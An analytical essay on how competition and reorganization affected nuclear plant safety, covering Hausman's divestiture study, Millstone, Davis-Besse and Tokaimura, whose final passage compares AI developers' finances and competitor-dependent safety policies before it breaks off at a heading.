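The effect on electricity production is the best established. Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and more concentrated ownership were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. They valued the extra power at $2.5 billion a year at average wholesale prices. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011), NBER's summary of an earlier version of the study, describes reactor-level data covering 40 years of operation and reports a gain of 10 percentage points. Karney (2019), in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, replicated the finding that output rose.

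Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the comparison to reactors around the world and found that the effect of restructuring on reliability varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. American reactors also ran more reliably than those in other rich countries that had liberalized earlier and more thoroughly, so competition alone does not explain good performance.

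The hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells 7.9 million MWh a year would bring in about $24 million more if it produced 10% more power and sold it at $30 per MWh. Cutting 200 jobs would save $20 million. An owner therefore had similar financial incentives to run the reactor harder and to employ fewer people, and could do both.

Shorter outages are also hard to interpret, because a company can shorten one by planning it better or by doing less maintenance. Hausman repeats a newspaper's account of Entergy flying a specialist and his equipment between two of its reactors on the company jet to repair a generator. A utility with one plant would have found that harder to arrange. But an owner that skipped an inspection would also have restarted its reactor sooner. The production figures would look the same in both cases, so only safety records could separate the two explanations.

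### Fewer incidents at the reactors that changed hands

Hausman collected those records for 103 American reactors, of which 48 moved from regulated utilities to companies selling power at market prices and 55 did not. Economists call the move divestiture. Some utilities sold a reactor to an outside company, while others transferred it to their own unregulated subsidiary. Here, "sold" refers to both, although a transfer within a group could leave the same people in charge.

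Safety records were improving across the whole industry, so comparing incidents before and after a sale would be misleading. Hausman therefore used the unsold reactors to estimate how the sold ones would have changed without a sale. If unsold reactors went from 1.0 incident a year to 0.7, and sold ones from 1.0 to 0.6, this method would attribute the shared drop of 0.3 to the industry's general progress and the extra 0.1 to the sales.

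She chose five measures that a company would find hard to hide or manipulate. Initiating events are unplanned shutdowns and power changes, which inspectors can see in the plant's metered output. Escalated enforcement covers the NRC's more serious notices of violation, fines and orders. The other three are fires, the total radiation dose to workers and the average dose per worker. The table's final column adjusts for sold reactors running more.

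| Measure, per year | Years of data | Unsold reactors, 1996–98 | Reactors later sold, 1996–98 | Estimated change after sale | Change for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | 1988–2009 | 1.05 | 0.92 | −17% | −28% (significant at 1%) |
| Fires | 1991–2009 | 0.085 | 0.056 | −46% | −54% (significant at 10%) |
| Escalated enforcement actions | 1996–2009 | 0.75 | 0.98 | −35% (significant at 10%) | −42% (significant at 5%) |
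| Total worker dose (person-rem) | 1974–2008 | 148 | 164 | −25% | −93% |
| Average worker dose (rem) | 1974–2008 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −18% | −69% |

Every estimate points towards better safety, but most are imprecise. None of the five unadjusted changes is significant at the 5% level, meaning that changes at least this large would turn up by chance more than one time in 20 if the sales had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for initiating events runs from a fall of 36% to a rise of 6%. The interval for fires runs from a fall of 77% to a rise of 25%, because the whole industry had only about 100 fires in 14 years. Hausman also described the large adjusted figures for radiation as imprecise.

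The adjusted figures look stronger partly because they divide incidents by output. A reactor that has 17% fewer incidents and produces 10% more power has about 25% fewer incidents per megawatt-hour. This is a fair way to judge how well the owner runs the plant, but the smaller unadjusted reduction matters more to people who live nearby, because they face the total risk over the year.

The thesis claims only that safety did not deteriorate and improved on some measures. The abstract of the published article, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014), says that safety improved. The thesis's weaker claim fits the unadjusted numbers better.

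Hausman also checked whether the new owners were merely hiding problems. The NRC can penalize a company for giving it incomplete information or for punishing employees who raise safety concerns. Both kinds of violation were less common after a sale, though they are too rare to support firm conclusions. Her main results, except those for radiation, held when she left out Exelon, the company with the most sold reactors (17). Most results also held when she dated the change from each state's deregulation instead of from the sale, but the result for initiating events did not.

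The main dispute was also about initiating events. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) replicated Hausman's work and corrected what they considered errors in method and data. The effects of the sales became much smaller and less significant. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect on initiating events was no longer robustly significant. Hausman had found her results stable when she dropped each year in turn, but that check would not reveal a result that depended on the two years together. She responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (Hausman 2019), published in the same journal.

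A benefit that depends on the last two years might be real, or it might be luck. Hausman had found signs that sold reactors kept improving, as they would if the new owners were learning, and the benefit would then be largest in the latest years. The dispute is about whether the sales made reactors safer on this measure, and the replication does not support the fear that they made reactors less safe.

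### Why sold reactors might have improved anyway

Hausman's method works only if sold and unsold reactors would have had similar safety trends without the sales. She had good reason to think so, because states restructured their electricity markets for political and economic reasons, and she knew of no case in which a poor nuclear safety record had influenced the decision to restructure. Before the sales, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the five safety measures.

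In 1996–98, the reactors that owners later sold produced 70% of what their design allowed, against 82% for the others, mostly because a few plants had very long outages. Plants recovering from a bad period tend to improve whoever owns them. The NRC's enforcement actions had also been rising at the later-sold reactors, so the drop after the sales may partly be a return to normal. Hausman's comparison, like Davis and Wolfram's, uses many years of data, which reduces the influence of a few bad years but does not remove it.

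Sellers and buyers also affected the results. A utility that expected trouble finding a buyer had a reason to repair its plant first, and buyers chose which plants to take. Hausman counts improvements made before a sale as part of its effect. That is reasonable for judging what the American policy achieved, but less helpful for predicting what would happen to a plant that nobody wants to buy.

Other factors probably made the benefit look smaller. Owners of sold and unsold reactors belonged to the same industry bodies, including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. If regulated utilities copied methods that the new owners had developed, both groups would have gained from the sales, and the gap between them would have shrunk.

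The hardest problem is that competition could affect a plant before it was sold. A utility that expected deregulation might cut maintenance years ahead. Any resulting harm would then fall in the "before" period, when a regulated company still owned the plant, and would make the sale's effect on safety look better than it was.

### Millstone and Ontario Hydro

Something like this happened at Millstone, the Connecticut plant that NIRS had cited to the NRC as a warning about economic pressure. All three reactors shut down between late 1995 and early 1996, and the NRC would not let them restart until the plant's owner, a regulated company called Northeast Utilities, had dealt with extensive safety problems. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never ran again. *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2005), by Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal, traces the shutdowns to management's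 strategy of holding down spending on its nuclear plants as it prepared for competition.

Both sides can use this case. A reactor that earns $720,000 a day loses about $525 million in two years of shutdown, as much as the hypothetical owner would save in 26 years by doing without 200 staff. Neglect was therefore a very bad financial decision, as the industry's argument predicts. But the risk of that loss did not stop the managers, because the savings were immediate and the shutdown came years later. The argument that profit protects safety depends on managers foreseeing the loss and still being in charge when it happens.

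Millstone also shows a limit of Hausman's comparison. She studied reactors that were operating at the start of 2000, so her sample excludes the Millstone reactor that closed for good. The company sold the other two in 2001, so their long shutdowns count against the old, regulated ownership. If MacAvoy and Rosenthal are right about the cause, the comparison attributes some of the harm from approaching competition to regulated ownership.

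Ontario Hydro was still a public monopoly when it laid up seven reactors after cutting costs. Its case is good evidence that financial pressure can weaken a nuclear operator, but poor evidence against competition in particular. Canada's later success in Benson's figures may also be partly due to this low starting point.

Millstone and Ontario Hydro show that cost cutting can lead to trouble, and that the decline may last for years before a regulator or new management stops it. People study these cases because they went wrong, so they can't show how often this happens. Many other nuclear companies were reducing costs in the same decade without having to shut several reactors.

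### What happened in aviation and rail

Researchers who studied deregulation for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2001 examined industries that had already gone through it, including British nuclear power and two American industries, airlines and railways, that had been deregulated more than 20 years before. They reviewed published work and interviewed managers, regulators and union representatives, but did no statistical analysis of their own. Because the commission had asked them to concentrate on possible harm, they listed dangers and did not estimate the overall effect.

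Even so, they reported that both American industries generally had better safety records after deregulation than before. One study they reviewed found that airlines ran their engines for longer between overhauls without more engine failures. Railways halved their workforce but spent five times as much each year on their track, and accidents linked to track condition became less of a problem. Evans later reviewed railway reform in several countries, including Britain and Japan, and found no evidence in the few available studies that restructuring had harmed safety.

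The researchers found that badly planned mergers at airlines and railways led to safety problems. Federal investigators named fatigue and inadequate staffing among the causes of major railway accidents. There were also concerns that railway employees were reporting fewer of the problems they saw. The link between poor profits and poor safety seemed strongest in small, unprofitable companies, so a good industry average could hide the firms most likely to have an accident.

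They also warned against expecting the same good results at nuclear plants. Aviation had been getting safer for decades as technology improved. The railways became more profitable once they could drop unprofitable routes, and their safety regulator became more active at about the same time. In Britain, subsidies protected the nuclear companies in the first years, and the inspectorate had hired extra staff in advance. The American aviation regulator, by contrast, had lost staff and money around the time of deregulation and later found it had too few people.

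### The risks of the transition

The researchers thought the size and speed of the changes were themselves a danger. A newly merged company may reorganize its plants while some staff are leaving and others are learning new duties. This may last only a year or two, but an accident can happen in that time. The researchers also found that adjusting to competition was taking far longer than a single merger, with airlines and railways still changing after two decades.

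A long average can hide a bad first year. Suppose a reactor normally has one incident a year. After its sale, it has two in the first year and then 0.8 a year for nine years. Over the decade it has 9.2 incidents instead of 10, an 8% improvement, even though its risk doubled in the first year, when its organization was changing most.

A brief decline in safety after a sale could easily go unnoticed in Hausman's quarterly figures, because the drop in incidents she found was smaller than the ordinary variation from one quarter to the next. The improvement did not start immediately after a sale, which she took as a sign that the new owners needed time to adjust. In a University of Wisconsin-Madison news release about the 2001 study, lead researcher Vicki Bier said it was too soon to tell how the changes would affect the industry's improving safety trend.

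The researchers' point about unprofitable companies became more relevant later. Nuke Power Talk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, observed that early worries about deregulation had mainly concerned safety, but a major effect by then was the early closure of working reactors. Hausman had recognized that an owner planning to close a plant may skip repairs whose benefits would come later, while one that expects years of profit has a reason to maintain it. In Hausman (2014), an article for a general audience, she wrote that some ageing plants might struggle to make money in the long term. Her safety data end in 2009 and mostly describe owners who had recently taken on reactors they meant to keep.

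### More trouble from the grid

Competition also changed the electricity network around the plants, which could affect a reactor's safety whether or not its owner cut costs. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and its cooling systems need electricity, preferably from the grid, with diesel generators as backup. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and a tsunami then disabled most of the generators. Three reactor cores melted.

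After markets opened, the grid carried more power over longer distances than its designers had planned for. Tsai's *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety* examined reports from 104 American reactors between 1990 and 2011. It estimated that when a region adopted an organized wholesale market with an independent grid operator, grid faults that shut down a reactor or cut its outside power supply became significantly more likely, especially in summer, when demand for power is highest.

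Tsai traced the increase mainly to disturbances that grid operators had not expected or analysed, rather than to equipment failure or human error. This finding does not support the idea that grid companies had cut too much maintenance or staff. The danger came from running the network in a new way before people fully understood how it would behave.

This is compatible with Hausman's results, because she compared reactors by whether they had been sold, while Tsai compared them by whether they were exposed to a competitive market. A reactor could stay with its regulated owner while its grid joined such a market, as happened in California. If market grids caused extra shutdowns at these unsold reactors, sold ones would look better by comparison. This bias was probably small for California, since Hausman's results hardly changed when she left the state out.

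### What averages can show about rare accidents

None of this research directly measures the chance of a severe accident, and such accidents are too rare for a count to show whether the sales changed it. Suppose, for illustration, that the sales doubled the chance of a core meltdown from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000 per reactor each year. Over ten years, the 48 sold reactors would accumulate 480 reactor-years. The expected number of meltdowns would rise from 0.024 to 0.048, and the chance of seeing none would still be about 95%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one at the higher rate, researchers would need about 30,000 reactor-years, or more than 600 years of operation at those 48 reactors.

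That is why economists count smaller incidents instead. Hausman cites engineering work showing that initiating events account for much of the known risk from faults inside a plant, so a fall in their number is good news. But a severe accident also requires the safeguards to fail, so the risk is roughly the number of initiating events multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail each time.

If initiating events fall by 17%, as Hausman estimated, and the chance of failure stays the same, the risk also falls by 17%. If the chance of failure instead rises by 20%, the two changes almost cancel out (0.83 × 1.20 ≈ 1.0). If it rises by 50%, the risk goes up by about 25%, even though the plant shuts down less often.

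Her enforcement measure partly guards against this possibility, because NRC inspectors also check emergency equipment and preparedness. She argued that her measures would miss a growing danger only if it was unrelated to them, did not affect the plant's output and escaped the NRC's notice or enforcement. Many kinds of neglect would not meet all three conditions, but the loss of most of a company's safety analysts, as in the invented outsourcing plan, could meet them for years.

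## Can the harm from a reorganization be seen in advance?

A company could lose most of its safety analysts and still report good results for years. The British and American approaches differed mainly over when such damage becomes visible. British inspectors expected to foresee it from a company's proposal, before anyone left, while American inspectors expected minor faults to appear in the plant early enough for the company to correct them.

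The British approach, like the international guidance, treats a reorganization much like a change to equipment. Engineers replacing a valve can record what is there now, calculate how the new valve will behave, and test it before relying on it. If it fails, they can usually refit the old one. A company replacing a team can do each of these only in part.

### Recording how the work is really done

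The baseline is a company's record of its structure, staff and skills. Checking it is harder than checking a drawing of a pump against the pump, because people do not always work as their procedures describe. VTT's *Organisational Factors* reports that the documented organization can differ considerably from the real one, and that companies need continual effort to keep them in line. It summarizes ORFA, a European project that VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland, coordinated from August 1998 to December 1999. Researchers, a utility and the British and Swiss nuclear regulators took part.

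The ORFA partners also found that the results of organizational reviews often seemed to depend more on the reviewers than on the organization. Björn Wahlström, who had led ORFA, gave one possible reason in *Assessing the Influence of Organizational Factors on Nuclear Safety* (2001). He argued that an assessment is bound to be subjective when both the assessors and the people they assess have a stake in the result. Employees who expect job cuts have reason to make their work sound indispensable, and managers who want the cuts have reason to play it down.

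A reviewer can reliably establish some facts, such as how many people hold a qualification or who is on call. But a baseline of the existing organization can easily omit that night-shift operators phone one particular engineer when a reading puzzles them. If that engineer's post looks redundant on paper, a careful reviewer may approve the engineer's departure.

### Predicting what people will do

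In 1999 the NRC refused to let companies apply the equipment test to organizational changes because nobody could calculate their effect. The ORFA partners, some of whom supported regulating organization, agreed that the effect on safety was very difficult to predict. Changes can also affect safety through how employees interpret them. In 2001 the IAEA gave the example of a plant that cuts its cleaning staff. Workers may conclude that managers have lost interest in the condition of the plant, and equipment may deteriorate in areas the cleaners never touched. A reviewer who studied only the cleaners' duties would not predict this.

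In probabilistic safety analysis, engineers estimate the risk from equipment by listing the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and working out how likely each one is. Wahlström thought the method poorly suited to modelling organizations, but he suggested using its assumptions. If an analysis assumes that somebody will start a backup pump within 30 minutes, a reviewer can ask whether the new shift pattern leaves anyone free to do it. The reviewer does not need to know how much the risk of an accident would rise if nobody were free.

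This suggests that a review can often identify an ability the company is about to lose, but not when the company will next need it or what will happen without it. For the invented company that wants to keep four of its 16 safety analysts, a reviewer could find that none of the four would understand the calculations for a major pipe break. At British Energy's English subsidiary, managers could have checked whether the workload had fallen before they released people. Either check could reveal reason enough to delay the change without a forecast of accidents.

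The method works less well when the lost ability is hard to define. Willingness to report bad news may matter more than any one specialist, but a company cannot list it in a register. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledged in 2004 that reliable methods for assessing safety culture were only starting to develop, and advised companies and regulators to use the available methods anyway.

### Testing a team and undoing a change

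Engineers can test a new valve before relying on it by opening and closing it under the pressure it will face in service. A company can also test people, by having control-room crews practise on simulators or a contractor's analysts repeat old calculations to see whether they get the same answers. But these tests cover only the problems that somebody thought to include.

A staffing arrangement can work on ordinary shifts without showing whether people can handle an emergency, as happened on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha. Tait and Whitehead describe how the company temporarily promoted available employees to replace off-duty colleagues, including the platform's manager, without properly assessing the risks. On 6 July 1988, a gas leak caused a fire and a series of explosions. The manager in charge lacked the competence to deal with it and did not organize a proper evacuation, and 167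 people died.

A test can also become out of date, because confidence gained from smaller jobs can be a poor guide to a larger one. The Paks nuclear plant in Hungary contracted out the operation of its fuel cleaning system in 2000, and the job in April 2003 was much larger than earlier ones. The plant's own reactor operations staff had not developed, reviewed or approved the procedures. Fuel in the cleaning tank overheated, and all 30 assemblies were badly damaged when workers opened the lid and cold water entered.

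Reversing a reorganization is difficult even when the company can rehire its former staff. The IAEA estimated that an organization's culture typically takes three to five years to settle into a new lasting state. A company that restores its old structure after two years may therefore not recover its former habits or trust.

European railway rules address these difficulties more directly than the nuclear grades do. Tait and Whitehead explain that railway companies must judge the significance of a proposed change partly by how new and complex it is, whether they could monitor it throughout its life, and whether they could go back to the earlier system. Handing safety analysis to a contractor would look even more serious under these criteria than under British Energy's grades, because the company could not easily see the loss of understanding or restore it.

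### Harm that arrives years later

Some consequences of a reorganization appear soon afterward. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warned that others are likely to take a long time to appear and to become mixed up with the effects of other changes. Four accidents that investigators linked to reorganizations show how much the delay can vary. The dates come from Tait and Whitehead, except those for Longford, which come from Human Factors 101, a website by a former specialist inspector at Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

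| Organization | Earlier change | Accident | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esso's Longford gas plant, Australia | Moved engineers to Melbourne in 1992; reduced supervision in 1993 | Explosion and fires in September 1998; two deaths | 5 to 6 years |
| Paks nuclear plant, Hungary | Contracted out fuel cleaning in 2000 | Severe fuel damage in April 2003 | About 3 years |
| JCO uranium plant, Japan | Restructured about a year before the accident | Uncontrolled chain reaction in September 1999 | About 1 year |
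| Britain's Royal Air Force | Began cuts and restructuring after a 1998 defence review | Loss of a Nimrod aircraft in September 2006; 14 deaths | Up to 8 years |

This list shows that a single review six or twelve months after a reorganization could come far too early. Investigators found these cases by working back from accidents, so we can't use them to estimate how often reorganizations do harm or how long the harm usually takes to appear.

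Longford also shows how hard it is to prove the connection. Esso's safety management system required a risk assessment of such changes, but the company moved the engineers and reduced supervision without one. A royal commission found that operators lacked the knowledge to deal with the problem that led to the explosion. But six years later, investigators could not reconstruct what a reviewer in 1992 would have noticed. The commission called the link between the missing assessment and the accident "hard to evaluate", and said only that an assessment might have exposed weaknesses in training, communication and procedures.

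A simple calculation shows why the harm often appears late. Suppose that problems only a departed specialist could have solved arise at a plant at random, once every five years on average. The chance that none has arisen is about 82% after one year, 55% after three years and 37% after five. The plant has been less safe since the day the specialist left, but most reviews after one year would find nothing wrong, and the good record encourages managers to cut again.

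By the time the problem appears, the company may also have changed its shifts, computers and contractors, leaving several possible causes. The IAEA warned companies not to let precautionary monitoring of a finished project become permanent. That is sensible for a company running dozens of projects, but for a change like Longford's, ending the monitoring after two or three years would have been too soon.

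### Why good figures can hide a loss

Reactor trips (automatic emergency shutdowns) are a standard measure, but they can miss the damage from a reorganization. In the IAEA's example of a reorganized stores department, missing spare parts give a better warning.

Many things have to go wrong before a badly run storeroom causes a reactor trip. For example, a mechanic may need a pump seal that the storeroom doesn't have, so the plant postpones the repair and relies on its second pump. If that pump keeps working until the mechanic fits the seal three weeks late, the trip count doesn't change, even though the plant had no backup pump during the delay.

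Suppose the station normally has one trip a year, and the reorganization raises that to 1.1. It would take roughly 400 years of the station's records to distinguish the increase from chance. But if the number of repairs waiting for parts rises from two a month to ten, the maintenance manager will notice within weeks.

General measures, such as the number of reported faults or the plant's output, can improve while competence falls. But they let a regulator compare every plant on the same scale, which the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process depends on. A measure specific to one station, such as a count of missing seals, can't be used to rank 100 reactors.

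Somebody must work out how a particular change could go wrong before choosing a targeted indicator for it. The count of missing parts exists only because a manager asked what might happen to the stores. Prior review and monitoring therefore work better together than either does alone. Inspectors who first hear of a reorganization when faults appear are too late to choose a measure and record its normal level. Even with prior review, targeted indicators will miss problems that nobody imagined, so a company also needs some general inspection.

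### Davis-Besse and the limits of both approaches

Corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was a test of whether American oversight would catch a growing danger. The official review did not trace the corrosion to a reorganization, but it had the features that worried British inspectors: it developed slowly and out of sight while the reactor kept producing power.

The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water leaked through a crack in one of the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid. On 5 March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers repairing the nozzle saw it tip over. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches beside it. Acid had eaten through all 6.63 inches of steel. Only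 a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, was containing it. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the case, attributes the discovery to chance.

The task force concluded that the event was preventable. The company had failed to give safety problems proper attention, and the NRC, the plant and the industry had not followed up relevant experience. The NRC had also failed to use what it knew in its assessments of the plant. In 1993 it had accepted the industry's view that inspectors walking round the plant would find a leak long before it did serious damage. Later tests showed that acid from a nozzle leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly could remove about four inches of steel a year. At that rate, acid would get through the lid in about 20 months, less than the time between the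 plant's refuelling shutdowns in April 2000 and February 2002. Some people at the NRC knew of the test results, but few of the staff recognized their importance.

This is a strong reason not to rely on results for a warning. An inspector could have seen boric acid on the lid in April 2000, but nobody treated the deposits as a significant danger. They did not lead to a finding because the people judging them expected dry, harmless crystals.

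However, Davis-Besse also shows that prior control can fail. In 2001, after engineers found serious cracks at another plant, the NRC asked for inspections of the most vulnerable reactors by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant by 31 December, then received more information from the company and let it run until 16 February 2002, with extra precautions. The regulator had the power to stop the reactor, knew about the general danger and examined the company's written justification in advance, yet it allowed a dangerously corroded reactor to run for several more weeks. A power to halt a reorganization would be just as fallible if inspectors had to rely on a mistaken account from the company.

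The case also weakens the contrast between people and equipment. Engineers could measure and test steel and had decades of experience with acid leaks. Before 2002, Davis-Besse itself had at least two leaks where corrosion was much worse than expected. Engineers still predicted the steel's behaviour wrongly. Methods for reviewing equipment changes are better developed than those for reviewing organizational changes, but they can also be wrong.

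The task force made 51 recommendations to the agency, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

### JCO and a reorganization under price pressure

The accident at Tokaimura in Japan is closer to the dispute over reorganizations. On 30 September 1999, workers at JCO, which processed uranium into material for nuclear fuel, poured several times the permitted amount of enriched uranium solution straight into a tank, bypassing equipment intended to prevent a chain reaction. This set off a chain reaction that exposed three workers to high levels of radiation. One had died by the time the official Japanese inquiry reported that December, according to a translated summary of its findings posted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a second died later.

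Competition reached JCO through its customers. The government made Japanese power companies cut their prices by an average of 4.21% in 1996 and 4.67% in 1998, and the companies looked abroad for cheaper fuel. JCO's revenue fell by about 48% between 1993 and 1998, and its pre-tax profit dropped from ¥400 million to ¥97 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura*.

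Tait and Whitehead report that JCO restructured about a year before the accident. The special crew in the building where the accident happened got more work and began working night shifts. Its most experienced member left because of a health problem that Tait and Whitehead attribute to the new conditions. The remaining crew included inexperienced people under pressure to finish quickly, which contributed to their decision to bypass the procedure. Tait and Whitehead summarize the underlying causes as poor safety culture, inadequate training and inadequate regulation, and say the badly managed restructuring contributed to them.

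A reviewer in 1998 could have seen several of these dangers. The extra work and night shifts were part of the plan, and a baseline assessment should have shown how much the crew depended on one experienced person. Nobody could have predicted that this person would fall ill, but a sensible reviewer would have asked who could take over.

The same reviewer might have missed another danger. JCO had already simplified its fuel processing in the mid-1990s, and the police investigated a manual from that period. If workers had started taking shortcuts before the restructuring, a review that compared the new crew with the approved procedure would have wrongly assumed that workers had been following it. The reviewer would have needed to examine how the crew actually mixed uranium.

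Judging JCO by its results would have been worse still, unless an inspector had watched the crew at work. A shortcut saves time, so it tends to improve production figures until it causes an accident. NRC staff were more confident after reviewing the official reports. They concluded that their oversight made a similar accident unlikely at American fuel plants and needed no revision, arguing that existing American controls would have prevented the failings at JCO. They may be right about the rules on handling uranium, but they were judging their own agency's programme, and their argument does not show that American inspectors would have noticed a crew losing its experience.

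The inquiry also criticized the regulators, which limits how strongly the JCO case supports the British approach. Even if Japan had adopted Licence Condition 36, it would have achieved little if inspectors did not visit the building, question the workload or recognize what the missing expertise meant.

### What research says about prior review

Both cases show, in hindsight, what reviewers might have noticed. To know whether prior review makes plants safer, researchers would need to compare reviewed reorganizations with similar unreviewed ones. The main Nordic and European projects of the period did not make this comparison.

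The ORFA researchers collected 15 models of how organizations affect safety and examined 13 of them in detail. They surveyed utilities and regulators, and in October 1999 presented their draft to 68 people, including senior managers and regulators, at a seminar in Madrid. The participants concluded that no particular method could guarantee that a reorganization was adequate, but that companies still had to justify the change. The project's conclusions are the considered opinions of experienced people, and VTT reports that the project made no specific effort to validate them.

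In 2001, Wahlström found "very few, if any" methods for assessing how organizational changes affect safety, and there was no agreed standard for a good nuclear organization. He also thought that companies changing rapidly might not learn from experience fast enough to prevent incidents. This is an argument for planning ahead, but it does not show that the available planning methods work.

*Learning Organizations for Nuclear Safety*, by Wahlström, Wilpert and colleagues, describes LearnSafe, the project that followed ORFA. It began in November 2001 with 14 partners, a budget of about €1.2 million and a schedule of 30 months. Several nuclear plants took part, but the regulators from ORFA were no longer partners. In the first phase, the researchers asked managers and safety experts which challenges they expected in running their plants safely. The aim was to give managers better tools for handling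 change and learning from it. Such a study can reveal problems that managers recognize, but its design would not measure whether a review had prevented an accident.

Experience in Britain gives a little more evidence. The former inspector behind Human Factors 101, whose work covered hazardous industries generally, reports that in the 2000s colleagues asked for support on organizational change more often than on any other topic, and that in several cases inspectors served formal notices over it. Inspectors could therefore find reorganizations they considered bad enough to act against, but this does not show how many accidents they prevented, if any. In the nuclear industry, the regulator later warned about splitting up changes and giving them undeservedly low grades. These are ways the British condition could fail, but the warnings do not show how often it did.

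Measuring the condition's effect on safety would be hard. It applied to every British licensee, so there is no British group without it to compare against. The event counts would also be small. Suppose that British Energy's eight stations each had one unplanned shutdown a year before the condition and 0.8 afterwards. Over ten years on either side, researchers would count about 80 shutdowns and then 64. If the condition had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that wide nearly one time in five. Shutdowns would also be a poor measure, for the same reason that trips are a poor measure of a stores department.

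Researchers could test how well the reviews predicted problems by taking a few hundred old proposals written under the British condition and comparing the dangers that managers named with the problems that later appeared. If changes in the lowest grade caused as much trouble as those in the highest, the grading would not be working. The study could count both missed dangers and safeguards that nobody needed. It would be weakest on the changes that inspectors stopped, because nobody can observe what would have happened if British Energy had merged its technical teams on 1 January 1999.

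## How closely AI developers resemble the utilities of the 1990s

How far the lessons from British Energy and Davis-Besse apply to AI developers depends on how similar their situations are. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have disclosed enough to compare. Both must compete for customers, as electricity companies did after liberalization, and a serious failure at either could harm people who never bought anything from it. But Anthropic has been hiring quickly, while British Energy was cutting staff.

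### Pressure to grow

A reactor owner had a limited amount of electricity to sell at a price it did not control, so it looked for savings. But Anthropic earns more mainly by selling more. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The figures come from the company's October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering.

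Anthropic's customers can switch to a developer with a better model, whereas American households could not change their electricity company before liberalization. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and called this "not good growth". He thought the company had struggled against OpenAI and others because users disliked some of its recent models and OpenAI's new one, Astra, was impressive. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

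Anthropic must also make large payments regardless of its sales. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. That half would average more than $100 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of about $67 billion. The utilities' construction debts were for plants they had already built, whereas Anthropic has committed to pay for computing capacity that its present income would not cover, so it needs to keep growing or raise more money.

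Public shareholders may add to the pressure, though they have little power to impose their wishes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members should have no financial stake elects most of the directors. The company must also balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

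Neither a nuclear utility nor an AI developer would bear the full cost of its worst accident. American law caps what reactor owners pay after an accident. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Developers' own safety policies provide the clearest evidence that competition affects safety decisions. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised in it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic said the decision reflected "heightened competition"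 and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now ties the company's promises to delay to what its competitors do. The strictest promises apply to a "highly capable" model. A model meets this definition if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically and automated research is the probable cause.

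If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay its work to achieve this "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make similar arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its work if it has to.

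Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic reasons that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Nuclear power was different, because a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not make anyone else's reactor more dangerous. However, every developer can use the same argument at once, and each has to judge its rivals' precautions from incomplete information. Anthropic admits that it will often be unable to tell for certain which situation it is in, and wrote that the one it fears had not yet arisen.

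The policy does limit the use of this argument, though only through checks inside the company. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals already pose similar risks, its board and the trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must explain how its precautions compare with its competitors'.

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a clause on rivals since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

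British Energy's licence obliged it to keep its own sites safe whatever anyone else did, so it could not have answered the 1999 audit by pointing to a less careful competitor.

### Pauses that cost money

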